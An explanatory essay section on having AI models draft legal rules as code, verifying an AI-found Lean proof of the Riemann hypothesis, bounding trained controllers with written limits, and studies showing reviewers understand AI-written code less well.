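Written rules suit benefits, but writing and updating them takes a lot of work. An AI can draft them. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for turning law into code, designed so that each paragraph of a law can stand beside the code that carries it out. Laws often state a general rule and add exceptions, sometimes pages later, and Catala follows the same pattern. In the discount program, the income test would be the general rule, and line 1, on households of five or more, would be an exception beside the paragraph that creates it. Merigoux and colleagues also proved that the core steps of translating Catala into ordinary code are correct. That proof doesn't cover the step from the law to Catala, which a lawyer and a programmer normally do together.

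With AI, the discount office could proceed like this:

1. Two AI models each draft code for every paragraph of the regulation, without seeing the other's draft.
2. A program called a solver searches for households that the two drafts would treat differently.
3. A lawyer decides each of these cases, and a programmer corrects the code.
4. The office runs the code on past cases that people outside the project decided.
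5. The lawyer and the programmer approve the code. From then on it decides alone, and the AI models play no further part.

Suppose the regulation adds 2,000 euros to the income limit "for a pensioner". One draft applies the increase only if the applicant draws a pension, and the other also applies it if her husband does. The solver would find a couple with an income between 16,000 and 18,000 euros in which only the husband draws a pension. The lawyer then has to decide whether the higher limit applies to that couple.

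Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, made this kind of comparison with nine models and ten provisions of EU law. Drafts with similar structures still gave different results in many cases. The models split about evenly on whether the AI Act forbids the police to use an AI system that categorises people by race from their biometric data, a question on which legal commentators also disagree. So an AI that drafts a rule may settle an open legal question, and a reviewer who sees only one draft may not notice.

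The drafts have improved quickly. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, passages of French tax and benefits law to translate into Catala. With 16 examples, it produced valid Catala 88.8% of the time, but valid code can still be wrong. The drafts they examined contained invented dates, and one left out an exception. They thought such drafts might help a lawyer and a programmer but didn't claim the drafts were usable without changes. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which covers experiments with American food aid and health insurance, also concludes that people must review the output, and adds that models do better when the policy is simple.

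A year later, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had models turn American tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines. The test used 51 tax returns written by accountants, which the model had never seen. GPT-6 got 66% of them right when it worked them out itself, with access to the web. When it instead wrote a program and corrected it against worked examples, the program got all of them right. By the rule of three, though, a program that passes 51 tests could still have an error rate of nearly 6%. Tax forms are also an easy case, because they already break the law into numbered steps.

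This design's weakness is that the reviewer may misread the law the same way the AI does. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote rules for deciding whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise and compared the results with 10,901 yearly disclosures by listed companies. The rules matched 83 to 86% of the disclosures. After Bae added one provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, the rules matched 89 to 90%.

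That provision is in an addendum, not in the main text of the law. A drafter and a reviewer who both read only the main text will agree on a wrong answer, so the fourth step needs cases that outsiders decided. Those cases can be wrong too, since a company can misstate its own status. The addendum can also be read in two ways. Where the two readings led to different results, 130 of 189 disclosures fitted Bae's, but that majority doesn't settle what the law means.

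Reviewers also overlook obvious mistakes. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small test in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT translated four legal statements into formal rules. The researcher who judged the results did not notice three of the failures until writing the paper.

### A proof that nobody had to read

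Human review matters less when a computer can check the output. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the proof came without a paper and consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than five years without sleep to read it.

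Nobody had to. The check worked like this:

1. Experts had already stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and examined the wording carefully. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Alpöge and Claude produced a proof. How they found it made no difference to the check.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof ended in exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, confirmed that every step was valid.

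The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several checkers, a sensible precaution because Lean's own checker had turned out to have a bug earlier in the year. Two of the other checkers have been proved never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

Understanding the proof took longer than verifying it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks, and all 175,187 files passed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also offers a 265-page guide for human readers, written with three AI systems. In its 22 November version, the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, although the Lean proof has no such gaps. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues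 at Anthropic posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, also produced with Claude. Reading that version would take about nine days at the same speed, and understanding it would probably take much longer.

A checked proof establishes only the statement it proves, so a mistake in that statement can make the check useless. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. But the two-line version covers the natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

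People would notice the mistake in a statement that no one could prove. A statement that is true but isn't the one they wanted is more dangerous. Suppose an AI writes a program that sorts applications by date, and proves that the output is always in the right order. A program that discards every application and returns an empty list would also meet that requirement. The statement must also say that the output contains the same applications as the input. Even then, the proof doesn't show how long the program takes or whether it leaks people's data.

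People can also take a proof to cover more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might have assumed so. Some statements are also hard to check. The definitions behind the statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code.

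Ordinary software has more requirements than a theorem, and people rarely state them all. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application written in Lean. The developer proved only a few of the application's properties and used standard tests for the rest.

The discount office would gain nothing from adding a checker to verify an opaque model's decisions. To check each decision against the law, the checker would have to work out the correct decision itself, so the office could use the checker alone. The design is useful when finding an answer is much harder than checking it, as with proofs.

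### Written limits around a trained model

For many tasks, people can't write a complete checker but can write limits that the output must respect. In an aircraft with a trained controller, this could work as follows:

1. The network proposes a movement of the controls.
2. A short written program predicts whether the aircraft would stay within a safe range of speeds and angles.
3. If so, the movement goes ahead.
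4. If not, a simple written controller takes over.

Engineers could then try to prove that the aircraft never leaves the safe range, whatever the network proposes. They would have to assume that the sensors are accurate and that the program predicts the aircraft's motion correctly. The 737 MAX's software acted on readings from a faulty sensor, and a limit that relied on the same sensor would have failed too.

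Limits also don't prevent poor choices within them. Suppose the discount office lets a network set hardship grants, and a written rule keeps every grant between 100 and 300 euros. No mistake can cost an applicant more than 200 euros. But if Marta gets 100 euros, no written rule explains why she didn't get 300. The office could narrow the range to between 190 and 210 euros, but that would leave the network so little to decide that the office would hardly need it.

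Written rules can also make the decision while a model supplies some of the facts. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) applies this to a part of Dutch insolvency law that lets creditors challenge certain transactions made before a bankruptcy. People wrote the rules in Catala, and a language model fills in the inputs. The rules are traceable, but the trace can end at an answer from an opaque model. If a model read Marta's letter and wrongly recorded that she lives alone, the six rules would run correctly but apply a limit of 14,000 euros, which is wrong for her household. The office should therefore list in its decision every fact that a model supplied, so that Marta can correct any errors. That is much easier for her than disputing a network's score.

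### Whether AI-written code removes the trade-off

An AI that can easily write rules might seem to remove the need to choose between accuracy and transparency, because it could express its abilities as code that people could read.

A correct rule may exist but be too expensive to program. Direct File, the American tax authority's own filing system, took more than two years to build and cost at least 16 million dollars, according to Han and colleagues. If an AI can do most of this work, an agency has less excuse in such cases for using a trained model instead of rules.

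Writing a system as code doesn't make it short or easy to follow when nobody knows the rule for the task. For example, an AI could write a program to recognise tumours in scans. If the program was as accurate as a network, it would probably contain an enormous number of conditions on pixels, with no legal text or medical theory to compare them with. Suzuki and Wang's limit applies to such a program as much as to a network.

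Even where a rule exists, people have to understand the code before they can take responsibility for it, and they seem to understand code less well when an AI wrote it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small programming tasks. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. They then looked for mistakes that the researchers had planted in all three programs.

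| Program | Planted mistakes found | Time per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The times are estimates that allow for differences between people and tasks. The chatbot also cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15 and added only half a minute to the search for planted mistakes, so it still saved time overall on tasks this small. Some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code less well, and ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially. The chatbot ran on a fairly small model.

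The gap was larger in a study of AI agents, which edit the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a simple web game. Some used an agent, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built better games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then extended their game without an agent, those who had used one did only slightly better, although they started from better code. Novices with an agent produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less.

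In an earlier study, *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 people used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to work on an existing program. They worked faster but understood the program no better, and ten of them said Copilot hadn't helped them understand it.

Someone who reviews an AI's draft without having worked on it is most like the people in the last row of the table, although none of these experiments tested a lawyer and a programmer with weeks to review a benefits program. If a draft contained 20 mistakes and reviewers found two thirds of them, six or seven would remain in the program used to decide real cases.

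The office could test its own reviewers the same way, by planting ten mistakes in a draft before the review. If the reviewers found only eight, the office should expect that they had also missed about a fifth of the real mistakes. Some of the planted mistakes would have to be misreadings of the law, such as a missing transitional provision, because a reviewer who notices every reversed condition may still overlook those.
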